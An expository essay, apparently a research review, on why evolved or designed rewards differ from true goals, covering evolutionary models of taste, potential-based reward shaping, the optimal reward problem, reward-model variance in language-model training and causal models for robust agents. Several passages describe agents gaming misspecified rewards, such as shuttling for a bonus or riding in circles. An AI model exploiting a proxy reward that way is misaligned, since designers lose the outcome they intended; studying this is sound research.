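An agent that misjudges the value of meat will misjudge it more in some situations than in others. A hunter may know the dangers of a particular hunt well, while someone with a steak in front of him knows little about whether he can safely skip it. Ideally the liking for meat would differ between the two cases, but selection can't attach a separate liking to every way of getting meat.

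It can, however, use the sight and smell of the steak. In the second half of the paper the agent still gets $y$ from eating in both situations, but when the food is present it also gets a utility $z$ from leaving it uneaten. The push towards the hunt is $y$, and the push towards the steak on the table is $y - z$. With the subscript 1 for the hunt and 2 for the table, Proposition 2 states that $z = 0$ is best only if there is some single value $t^*$ for which

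$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_1 \mid \delta_1 = t^*] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_2 \mid \delta_2 = t^*] = 0$$

This requires the agent's beliefs to be wrong by the same amount at the decisive point in both situations, which would be a coincidence.

In the paper's numerical example, rejecting succeeds half the time, and the agent's signal about this is noise between 0 and 1. Accepting succeeds 9/16 of the time on average in both situations, but the probability ranges only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the visible steak, compared with 1/8 to 1 for the hunt. So when accepting looks like a bad idea, it often is one for the hunt, but noise is more often the reason for the steak. The best push toward accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak. Eating is therefore mildly pleasant ($y = 1/8$), and leaving a visible steak is twice as unpleasant ($z = -1/4$).

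This describes temptation fairly well, and it explains why a dieter who is certain to refuse the steak may still prefer to avoid the steakhouse. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that the conflict is useful to the animal and needn't be a leftover from an older environment. Their rule of thumb is that poorer information calls for a stronger push, but it has exceptions. In another of their examples, the agent is better informed about the hunt, yet the hunt is the only thing that needs a correction.

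A similar argument applies to fear. Suppose, using the paper's invented figures, that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two people in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per attempt, but those who survive their first meal learn from the illness and stop. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against the snake than against the mushroom.

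*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) extends this approach to choices over time. Psychologists report that the utility that guides people's choices is routinely higher than the utility they then experience. Robson and Samuelson argue that this gap, too, may solve a problem of evolutionary design.

### What nature knows and what the animal knows

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) presents a separate model, in which an agent reasons flawlessly but has only part of the information it needs. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, but only the animal knows where food is today. The model treats that history as a principal, called "Nature", who chooses the animal's utility function much as the owner of a firm writes a manager's contract.

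Rayo and Robson settle on a utility function that contains nature's information and leaves the animal to work out the rest from what it sees. If the animal were born with that information, the best utility function would reward only offspring, but they find this assumption unrealistic. People, for example, are not born knowing anything about immune systems, yet mates with compatible ones seem to smell good to them. Rayo and Robson also reject a utility function that rewards exactly the right act in every local circumstance. It would make the animal an automaton with no reason to draw inferences, and an intelligent animal probably copes better than one with an immense list of instructions.

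Their simplest example shows how the two kinds of information combine. The animal chooses an amount $x$, and its fitness is $w = -(x - \sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the right amount, which nobody observes. Nature's estimate of it is $s$ and the animal's is $t$. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and $\lambda$ is nature's share of the total precision. The best choice is the weighted average $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$, and the animal will make it if its utility is

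$$U = w - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x - s)^2$$

The extra term penalises choices far from what worked for the animal's ancestors. As an invented example, suppose that $x$ is the amount of fat to store before winter, that nature's estimate is 80 with a variance of 400, and that the animal's is 50 with a variance of 1,200. Then $\lambda$ is 3/4, the penalty has a weight of 3, and the animal stores 72.5, with an expected squared error of 300. The error would be 1,200 for an animal that cared only about fitness, and so used only its own estimate, and 400 for one that used only nature's estimate.

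So taste and belief together reach the best choice that all the information allows, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels's agent recovered only part of its loss. Rayo and Robson get this stronger result by assuming that the animal makes no mistakes with the evidence it has, so the taste only has to supply the missing information. Their general proof also assumes that a higher $\sigma$ always makes more of every action worthwhile, and that doing more of one thing never makes another less worthwhile. The second condition rules out many ordinary choices, such as those between two activities that compete for the same hours.

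They illustrate the weighting with a hiker on Baffin Island in northern Canada. Rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker meets so many of them, yet polar bears cause more worry. The hiker seldom has a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an evolved aversion to doing so can be nearly absolute. But crossing a river often makes sense, so the hiker's own judgement of the current is useful.

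Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, restate the division with a forager deciding which foods to look for and where. Offspring depend on a mixed diet in the same way for many generations, so selection can build that relationship into utility. The places where each food grows change too fast for selection to follow, so the forager chooses where to look and how to divide its time between foods.

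### Do likings follow ignorance or value?

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that tastes fill gaps in an agent's beliefs by compensating for errors of prediction, a view they call Gap Theory. But they reject the claim that tastes are therefore uncorrelated with fitness, which they call the Non-Association Thesis and attribute to both pairs of economists.

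Their main point is that prediction errors need not be random. Suppose animals are cautious and predict only half of every effect. An act with a true advantage of 0.4 then appears to have an advantage of only 0.2, so the animal needs a liking of 0.2 to make up the difference. For an act with a true disadvantage of 0.4, it needs a distaste of 0.2. Tastes that correct these errors therefore also track the true value of acts. Korb and Brumley also conjecture that simple feelings probably evolved before prediction, that animals guided by feelings alone would have died out unless they liked what was good for them, and that prediction came too late to undo this link.

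The logical point is correct, but it weakens Samuelson and Swinkels's argument less than Korb and Brumley suppose. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that their formula $a/b$ makes valuable acts tend to attract strong likings, and deny only that value alone determines the strength of a liking. The objection applies more strongly to Rayo and Robson. In the abstract of a later version, Rayo and Robson (2013) call it inaccurate to think that a preference is proportional to an outcome's contribution to fitness, and write that the individual's ignorance of the outcome's significance determines the preference. An abstract of the same work for a seminar series at CREED in Amsterdam is milder and gives both significance and ignorance a role. Their mathematics fits the milder wording, since the fat-storing animal's utility depends on both nature's estimate of the right amount and the weight given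 to that estimate.

Korb and Brumley also ran simulations, the nearest thing to a test of the model. Agents lived on a 41 by 41 grid, chose between two acts, and, when they succeeded, placed a slightly mutated copy of themselves in a neighbouring cell. In the first experiment, beliefs stayed fixed while tastes evolved. The correlation between taste and fitness was 0.012 when agents underrated an act, −0.0125 when they overrated it, and indistinguishable from zero when they judged it correctly. The signs agree with Gap Theory, but a correlation of 0.0125 accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation.

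In the second experiment, agents that started by underrating the act developed an average taste of 0.88 when only tastes could evolve, and 0.63 when tastes and predictions evolved together from the start. Korb and Brumley read this as support for their history. But the taste also reached 0.72 among agents that overrated the act and couldn't improve their predictions, even though exactly offsetting their error would require a distaste. This probably happened because the two probabilities of success never changed during a run. In that case, which Samuelson and Swinkels set aside as trivial, any taste strong enough to produce the better choice works equally well. The agents also received no varying signals, so the experiment couldn't test whether tastes settle at the values Proposition 1 predicts.

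Korb and Brumley raise two further objections to the set-up. They think it absurd to limit an agent to what it perceives at the moment, because evolution would surely make use of memory. The model can allow for memory, since a signal may summarise anything the agent knows, including what it remembers. The problem comes from the single rule. They also object that counting only an individual's own offspring ignores help given to relatives, without which biologists can't explain altruism. This is a real gap in the model's definition of success, under which an animal that feeds its sister's young would look like a failure.

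### Is there a designer to have a goal?

A more basic objection is that selection doesn't aim at anything. A breeder who keeps only the palest moths is choosing paleness, though this also raises the measured fitness of pale colouring. Birds that eat the most visible moths also select for colour, and if soot darkens the trees, they begin to favour dark moths. Whatever trait is spreading has the higher fitness by definition. The paper *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness. On this view, selection favoured a liking for sweetness, and fitness measures how strongly it did so. It is therefore misleading to picture evolution as seeking offspring and accepting sweetness as a substitute.

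The models don't require evolution to have goals. Rayo and Robson call their principal a metaphor for a process of trial and error that they don't model. Samuelson and Swinkels need only assume that agents whose tastes bring more success become more common. The population then settles on the best $y$, and "evolution chooses $y$" is shorthand for that.

As the objection suggests, the shorthand depends on certain conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that one agent's success doesn't depend on what the others do. Without that assumption, selection can leave everyone worse off. A fruit bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread until the bushes have become tall trees, which put so much energy into their trunks that each bears less fruit than a bush did. A taste for fighting over food might spread in the same way without benefiting the average animal.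 The environment's statistics must also stay the same long enough for tastes to settle.

Even where these conditions hold, we still need to explain how a taste that would be a good design arose. In a related criticism, *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (Vromen, 2003) argues that Robson's earlier work overlooks useful distinctions from other evolutionary theories, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds a similar gap in theories that explain an animal's rewards by its bodily needs. These theories leave the origin of those needs to evolution, so a formal account of goals still requires a formal account of evolution. Researchers have let rewards mutate and compete in simulated populations since Ackley and Littman (1991),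 as *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) recounts.

Direct tests on living animals are difficult because Proposition 1 concerns how wrong an animal's ancestors were in their closest decisions, which nobody can now observe. The best indirect evidence in these papers comes from experiments by Cook and Mineka, which Rayo and Robson cite. Monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly became afraid of them after watching another monkey react fearfully to one, but it was much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. Rayo and Robson's model can explain this difference. If ancestral experience provides a lot of information about snakes and little about flowers, a companion's fear should have more influence when the object is a snake.

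## What should a designer reward when the learner is limited?

An engineer can change a learning program's reward, run it again and measure how much of the final goal it achieves, whereas nobody can rerun an animal's evolution with different tastes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, sometimes add hints to the reward that don't change which policy is best. At other times they give the program a goal different from their own, because that particular program then achieves more of what they want.

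### Acting well one step ahead

Suppose an agent starts at A in a chain of three places, A, B and G. It can move back and forth between A and B any number of times, and from B it can also step to G, where the task ends. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives a reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

The value of a place under the best policy, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

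$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in place $s$, and $s'$ is the place the agent reaches next. Each value depends only on the next reward and the values one step later. On the chain, $V^*(G)$ is 0 because nothing follows it, $V^*(B)$ is 1, and $V^*(A)$ is 0.9.

An agent at B that knows these numbers compares 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for stepping to G with 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for going back. It doesn't have to plan what to do at A, because A's value already includes that. With exact values, looking one step ahead leads to the same choices as working through the whole chain, even one with a thousand places, so the regret is zero. But if the agent put the value of A above about 1.11, it would wrongly turn back at B.

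This agent still has to know where each step leads. A common learning method called Q-learning removes that need too. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each place, which estimates the total reward from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After every step it moves the stored number part of the way towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

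The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The estimates become accurate only after a lot of experience. If they all start at zero, the agent learns nothing about a long chain until it first reaches the end. On a chain a thousand steps long, random wandering takes about a million steps to get there, so an engineer will naturally want to reward the agent for making progress.

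### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose the engineer pays 0.5 whenever the agent enters B. Going straight to the end now brings 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. But the agent can also collect the bonus on every second step by shuttling between A and B for ever, which brings

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1-0.81} \approx 2.63$$

The best policy is now never to finish the task. Any bonus above about 0.21 has this effect, so the bonus doesn't have to be especially large.

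In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), they gave the agent a small bonus for travelling in the right direction, but it rode in circles unless they also punished it for travelling in the wrong direction.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each place, and then pays

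$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every move from $s$ to $s'$. On the chain, set $\Phi(B)$ to 0.5 and the other two potentials to 0. Entering B from A then earns 0.45, and leaving B in either direction costs 0.5. One round trip is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Going straight to the end is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

| Policy, starting from A | No bonus | 0.5 for entering B | Bonus from the potential |
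|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to G | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Shuttle between A and B for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The proof takes only a few lines. Follow the agent along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the task ends, the potential of the final state is also left over, so the engineer has to set it to zero. With $\Phi(G) = -2$, finishing would be worth −0.72, and shuttling would again earn more.

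Conversely, according to the abstract of the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bonus that does not come from a potential may lead to a worse policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to such bonuses, and they describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal. Riding away would then subtract roughly as much reward as riding towards the goal had added.

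A bonus of this kind acts as a first guess about values, which experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that gets the bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its stored numbers for each place $s$. Substituting both into the Q-learning rule shows that they make the same corrections after the same experiences. Their numbers for a place always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action there, so the two learners rank the actions the same way.

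The best guess is the exact value, $\Phi = V^*$. Each correct step on the chain then earns 0 in total and turning back at B earns −0.19, so an agent with no foresight would act perfectly. In principle, the same calculation can produce points for people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an essay is due in two days and needs two evenings of work. An evening of work reduces the writer's enjoyment by 2 units, an evening of television adds 1, and handing in the essay on time is worth 10. Without discounting, the best total from the first evening on is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The best remaining total is 8 after an evening of work, but 1 after an evening of television, because the writer can no longer meet the deadline. Points equal to the change in value would give the writer +2 for working tonight and −5 for watching television. With enjoyment included, work totals 0 and television −4, so even someone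 who thinks only about tonight would work.

This assumes that the writer cares about points as much as about enjoyment, and that somebody has already worked out the values. The second assumption limits the method because, as Sorg observes, finding the best bonus of this form amounts to finding the value function of the best policy, which means solving the problem the learner was supposed to solve.

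### A goal the designer doesn't share

A shaping reward that meets the shaping theorem's conditions does not change which policy is best, but a limited learner may never find that policy because its life is too short, its memory is too small or its model is wrong. For such a learner, the designer need not choose a reward that has the same best policy as the final goal.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search problem, with evolution in mind. Sorg's version replaces evolution with an engineer:

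$$R^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

In the optimal reward problem, the designer chooses from a list of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{R}$. For each reward $R$ on the list, the learner $G$ pursues $R$ in the environment $M$, which produces a history $h$ of everything the learner saw and did. The designer scores that history by the final goal, $U_O$, and keeps the reward $R^*$ that has the best average score. $R^*$ need not resemble $U_O$. If the list includes $U_O$ itself, then by definition $R^*$ does at least as well as $U_O$ would have. We can only learn by experiment how much better it does and what sort of reward wins.

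In the first experiment, Q-learning agents lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners changed between lives. Each step the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness, the stand-in for reproductive success. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

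The best reward in the search made thirst unpleasant, giving a hungry agent −0.05 per step when thirsty and −0.01 when not. Every reward that beat the best of those based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and agents did best when it was 0.04. When rewards made not being thirsty too pleasant, agents drank more and ate too little. The best reward therefore gave agents a liking for a step towards the goal, though they had no beliefs of the kind that Samuelson and Swinkels's tastes correct, only limited time to learn that water leads to food.

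The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but once opened it stayed half open for a single step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it then. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent lived for 10,000 steps in one version and 20,000 in the other, with no food during the first half of the longer life. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best ones for both versions gave a hungry agent more reward when a box was half open than when none was. In the longer life, agents with this kind of reward spent the first half opening boxes, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for food had to learn about the boxes from that point on.

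*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of this work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, compares the box-opening to play. Psychologists distinguish doing something for a specific outcome from doing it because it is enjoyable in itself. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference is one of degree, because eating and playing both earn a reward for contributing to evolutionary success, but play contributes less directly. The reward again had to balance opening boxes against eating. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the winning reward did, but those agents spent less time eating.

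### Making up for a mistaken model

These agents would have learned good policies from the designer's own reward if they had lived long enough. The 2010 account adds a learner that would not. It lives on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when it is on the same square. It treats its current observation as a full description of the world, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has just found empty. It still plans as far ahead as its model allows.

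With a reward only for eating, this agent ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The planning agent did so badly because its model predicted food where it had found food before, and in most runs it got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not recently done in the same place. With this reward, the agent ate 408.7 worms. Its model was as wrong as before, but the reward for variety made it explore the corridors systematically.

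A bonus based on a potential could not have achieved this. The shaping theorem holds for any environment, including the imaginary one that the agent's model describes. The agent already planned perfectly within that model, so the bonus would not have changed its choices. Singh and colleagues make a similar point, adding that the influence of shaping disappears with continued learning, whereas this agent needs to explore for its whole life. Many engineers already give learning programs a bonus for exploring, but Sorg notes in his review of that work that they usually design it to fade as the program gains experience. An agent in the corridors would soon go hungry if it stopped exploring, because the worm keeps moving.

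Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested several other limits. In one experiment the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the longest route to a worm required eight. The reward for variety helped a lot at intermediate planning depths, and at some of them it was worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at zero steps, because the agent acted at random, and brought no benefit at eight or more, because the agent could plan a route to the worm from anywhere.

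Two more experiments gave the agent a model that was wrong about one part of its world. In the first, it couldn't tell apart the two squares of a dark room between the corridors. With a reward only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In the second, a fan blew it away from the worm, and it kept trying to push through. In both cases, the best rewards strongly penalised the agent for being where its model had recently predicted poorly, so it took the long way round.

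| What the agent gets wrong | Random movement | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets which corridors are empty | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Confuses two squares of a dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Ignores that the wind depends on the worm | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over 200,000 steps. The comparison agent in the top row remembers where it has looked. In the dark room, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the room. In the wind, it is the optimal agent, which also takes the long way round.

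The top row shows the largest improvement from the reward for eating to the best reward, mainly because the ordinary agent was stuck. Measured against the comparison agent, the best reward recovered about 65% of what was possible there and nearly everything in the other two cases. A penalty for poor predictions works well when the agent can avoid the place that confuses it, but it wouldn't help if the only route to the worm led through the dark room.

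The last two rewards were also less fragile than the thirst penalty. An agent given the best reward for the dark room earned 78.2 in the wind, and the best reward for the wind worked as well in the dark room as the dark room's own best reward. Rounding the weights made little difference. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, which seems right because there are only two environments and both have a grid and a worm. But it makes sense that a reward tied to the agent's own weaknesses would carry over more easily than one tied to boxes or water.

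A designer could also respond to these results by improving the agent. In Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the reward is only one part of the program, and the best program might combine a different reward with different settings elsewhere. Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that they compared agents using their rewards with conventional agents, not with the best agents the same resources would allow, because finding those is usually intractable. Tuning something other than the reward might therefore have produced some of the same gains. Their remaining experiment gives some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the results. They trained an agent to swing the tip of a two-jointed mechanical arm above a line, and adding a reward for the tip's height helped at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

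### One reward for a short life, another for a long one

If the best reward compensates for a learner's limits, it should change when the limits do. Sorg's thesis tests this by varying only the time available. The agent is again a Q-learner on a grid of 36 squares, with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer values each worm eaten at 0.04 and each fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, since the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat fish, it must pick up a worm and carry it past the barriers without eating it, and it must go back for a new worm for each fish.

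Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The results fell into three ranges:

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

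When the agent's lifetime is in the middle range, the designer does best by penalizing it for fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. An agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime of 20,000 steps, it could learn, but it wouldn't have enough time left to make up for the worms it had missed, so the penalty keeps it from trying. Above 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, and worms become a distraction from it.

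For comparison, Sorg tested rewards that kept the designer's ranking of fish, worms and hunger but could add the same constant to all three. With the best of these rewards, agents switched to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. So for lifetimes between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, an agent that shared the designer's preferences kept eating worms when it could have been fishing.

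The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward favoured fishing, because random actions made it more likely to eat the worm by accident on its way to the fish. A designer who changed only the amount of randomness and kept the old reward could therefore end up rewarding the wrong food.

### What the search costs

All these results depend on someone first finding a good reward, which can take a lot of computation. For each combination of learning rate and rate of random action, the shorter version of the boxes experiment tested 54,000 rewards in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each, or about 108 billion simulated steps. The researchers tried several combinations. They didn't try to search efficiently because they were studying what good rewards look like. Still, an engineer with that much computing time might prefer to use it to improve the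 agent.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish two claims about a reward. Weak mitigation means that the limited agent does better with some other reward than with the designer's own. Strong mitigation means that the agent does better by spending part of its computing time looking for such a reward than by spending all of it pursuing the designer's reward directly. Weak mitigation may still be worth having if the designer can use the reward for a long time after finding it. Natural selection is in this position, because every animal that inherits a taste benefits from the search that produced it.

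Bratman and colleagues tested the stronger claim by splitting an agent into two parts. The inner part planned its actions to earn whatever reward it received, and the outer part adjusted that reward and measured how well the agent met the designer's goal. One version of the outer part chose from 125 rewards, keeping each for a while because the effects of a change take time to appear. Another version adjusted the reward's weights continuously.

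On a small grid with food at the ends of corridors, the split agents did better than ordinary agents when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, it was better to use the time to plan further ahead, and an ordinary agent that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally. With a larger grid and a planner that sampled possible futures, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds if the agent had an accurate model. If the agent had to learn its model, the split agent did better at every time limit tested, partly because its rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the model. In a simulated taxi task, though, one version of the outer part did well when the inner part had an accurate model and badly when the inner part was still learning. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the inner part's changing behaviour may have misled the outer part.

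The largest test was the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions. The outer part learned one weight for each of the 64 squares, with the goal of winning games. The inner part's reward depended only on those weights and on which squares each side's pieces occupied. The extra learning nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding setting, but the split agent still won more than an ordinary planner given equal time. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against the same opponent. The ordinary planner apparently carried nothing over from one game to the next, so the comparison may partly show the value of remembering earlier games. A planner that used the same experience to learn the value of positions would have been a harder test. Sorg reports that designed rewards also did better than scores for the final positions of a search, in Othello and elsewhere, though that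 comparison is more about how well the rewards guide play than how hard they are to find.

Besides the computing time, someone has to score each run by the final goal. When that goal is rare or slow to appear, the designer has the same shortage of evidence as the forager that counts births. The designer must also know what the final goal is. Sorg assumes this but gives an example of how the assumption can fail. Someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find that it drives on the hard shoulder, because the reward doesn't penalize that.

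### When the true reward teaches slowly

More recent work on language models has reached a related conclusion. Developers fit a proxy, called a reward model, to people's choices, then train a language model to give answers that score highly on it. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the same order as the true preferences.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy alone does not make a reward model a good teacher. In an invented example, a language model gives one of two answers to a question, each about half the time. One reward model scores the answers 0.50 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.8. Both rank the answers correctly. But training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and the first reward model's scores differ so little that they give the learner only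 a weak signal. The variance of the scores, weighted by how often the learner gives each answer, is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.09 for the second.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

In the example, the variance is 900 times smaller for the first reward model, so this lower limit is nearly ten times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one that gives a very high score to a single answer that happens to be good. This proof is for a simplified language model that stores a separate number for every possible answer.

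In their main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Since human judgements are expensive, a high-quality reward model stood in for the true preferences. The researchers trained five reward models of varying accuracy. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, and used the true scores themselves for comparison. All seven were on a common scale.

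The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training questions, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the improvement in true reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the language model's own answers was −0.28, though it was negative partly because the squeezed model was deliberately included. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

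For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true scores. Its rewards had higher variance, which gave the language model more to learn from at the start. The advantage disappeared with longer training because the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall. A designer might therefore start with the proxy and switch to the true reward later, although each of these runs used a single reward throughout.

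Variance also depends on the learner, since it is measured only over answers that the learner is likely to give. A reward model that separates excellent essays from good ones offers little guidance to a language model that writes only poor ones. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and no single reward model worked best for all the language models. The reward model with the highest variance raised its own scores the most in every case, but it was inaccurate, and the gains didn't carry over to the true reward.

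## When can an agent do well without a causal model, and when must it have one?

An engineer who tries out thousands of rewards finds one that suits the world in which the trials ran. Whether the learner also needs to know how that world works depends on what might change later. Suppose an operator has to guess whether a pump in another building is running. The pump runs 70% of the time. A lever on the operator's panel is up when the pump is running and down when it is not, except that the two disagree 10% of the time. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the pump is running and $X = 1$ mean that the lever is up.

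An operator who assumes the pump is running when the lever is up and stopped when it is down is right 90% of the time, and no other rule does better. The probability that the pump is running when the lever is up is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and the probability that it has stopped when the lever is down is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The operator can learn both probabilities by keeping a log. The operator can't tell from the log whether the lever controls the pump or the pump moves the lever, but doesn't need to know as long as nothing changes.

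Then a colleague ties the lever down. If the pump moves the lever, this does not affect the pump, which still runs 70% of the time, so guessing "running" is right 70% of the time and copying the lever only 30%. If the lever controls the pump, there is a 79% chance that the pump has stopped, and copying is still best. The operator should switch to guessing "running" only if at least about 60% sure that the pump moves the lever, and cannot be sure of either direction from the old log.

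| What a colleague does | Copying is right, if the pump moves the lever | Copying is right, if the lever controls the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% (the best possible) | 90% (the best possible) |
| Ties the lever up | 70% (the best possible) | 95% (the best possible) |
| Ties the lever down | 30% (70% is possible) | 79% (the best possible) |
| Cuts the pump's power | 90% (100% is possible) | 34% (100% is possible) |

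The direction of the causal arrow matters only if someone ties the lever down. An operator who hears that the power is off should guess "stopped" whichever way the arrow points.

### Coping with every change

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to do well after every change of this sort. They call such a change a shift, meaning that the environment works differently when the agent acts than it did when the agent learned. The shifts they consider are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are tying a lever down, reversing it, and adding ten degrees to every thermometer reading. The agent must also do well under mixtures, in which chance decides which local intervention takes place.

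The theorems rest on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends, just as a guess about a pump doesn't affect the pump. There must be no single policy that is best under every possible set of probabilities. The list of variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all. The theorems also assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here, it also needs when it has to detect the shift itself.

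Suppose the agent adopts an optimal policy under each mixture, and an observer knows the utility function and can see these policies. For almost all tasks of this kind, the observer can then work out the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely another one varies but not its average, when the utility depends only on that average.

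A second theorem allows the agent some regret. The observer then recovers an approximate model, and for small regrets the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. This is the converse of the earlier result that a nearly accurate causal model is enough for low regret. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that, to keep control of the outcome through every disturbance, an agent has to take account of the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

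Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a treatment that cures certain diseases and has side effects. Symptoms there no longer indicate the same diseases as on the old ward. To judge these patients' risks immediately, without first observing what happens to some of them, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

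### How choices reveal the graph

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the operator always makes the best guess but can't see the lever. To learn how often the pump runs when the lever is tied down, the observer announces that a colleague will certainly tie it down and, with probability $1-q$, will also cut the pump's power.

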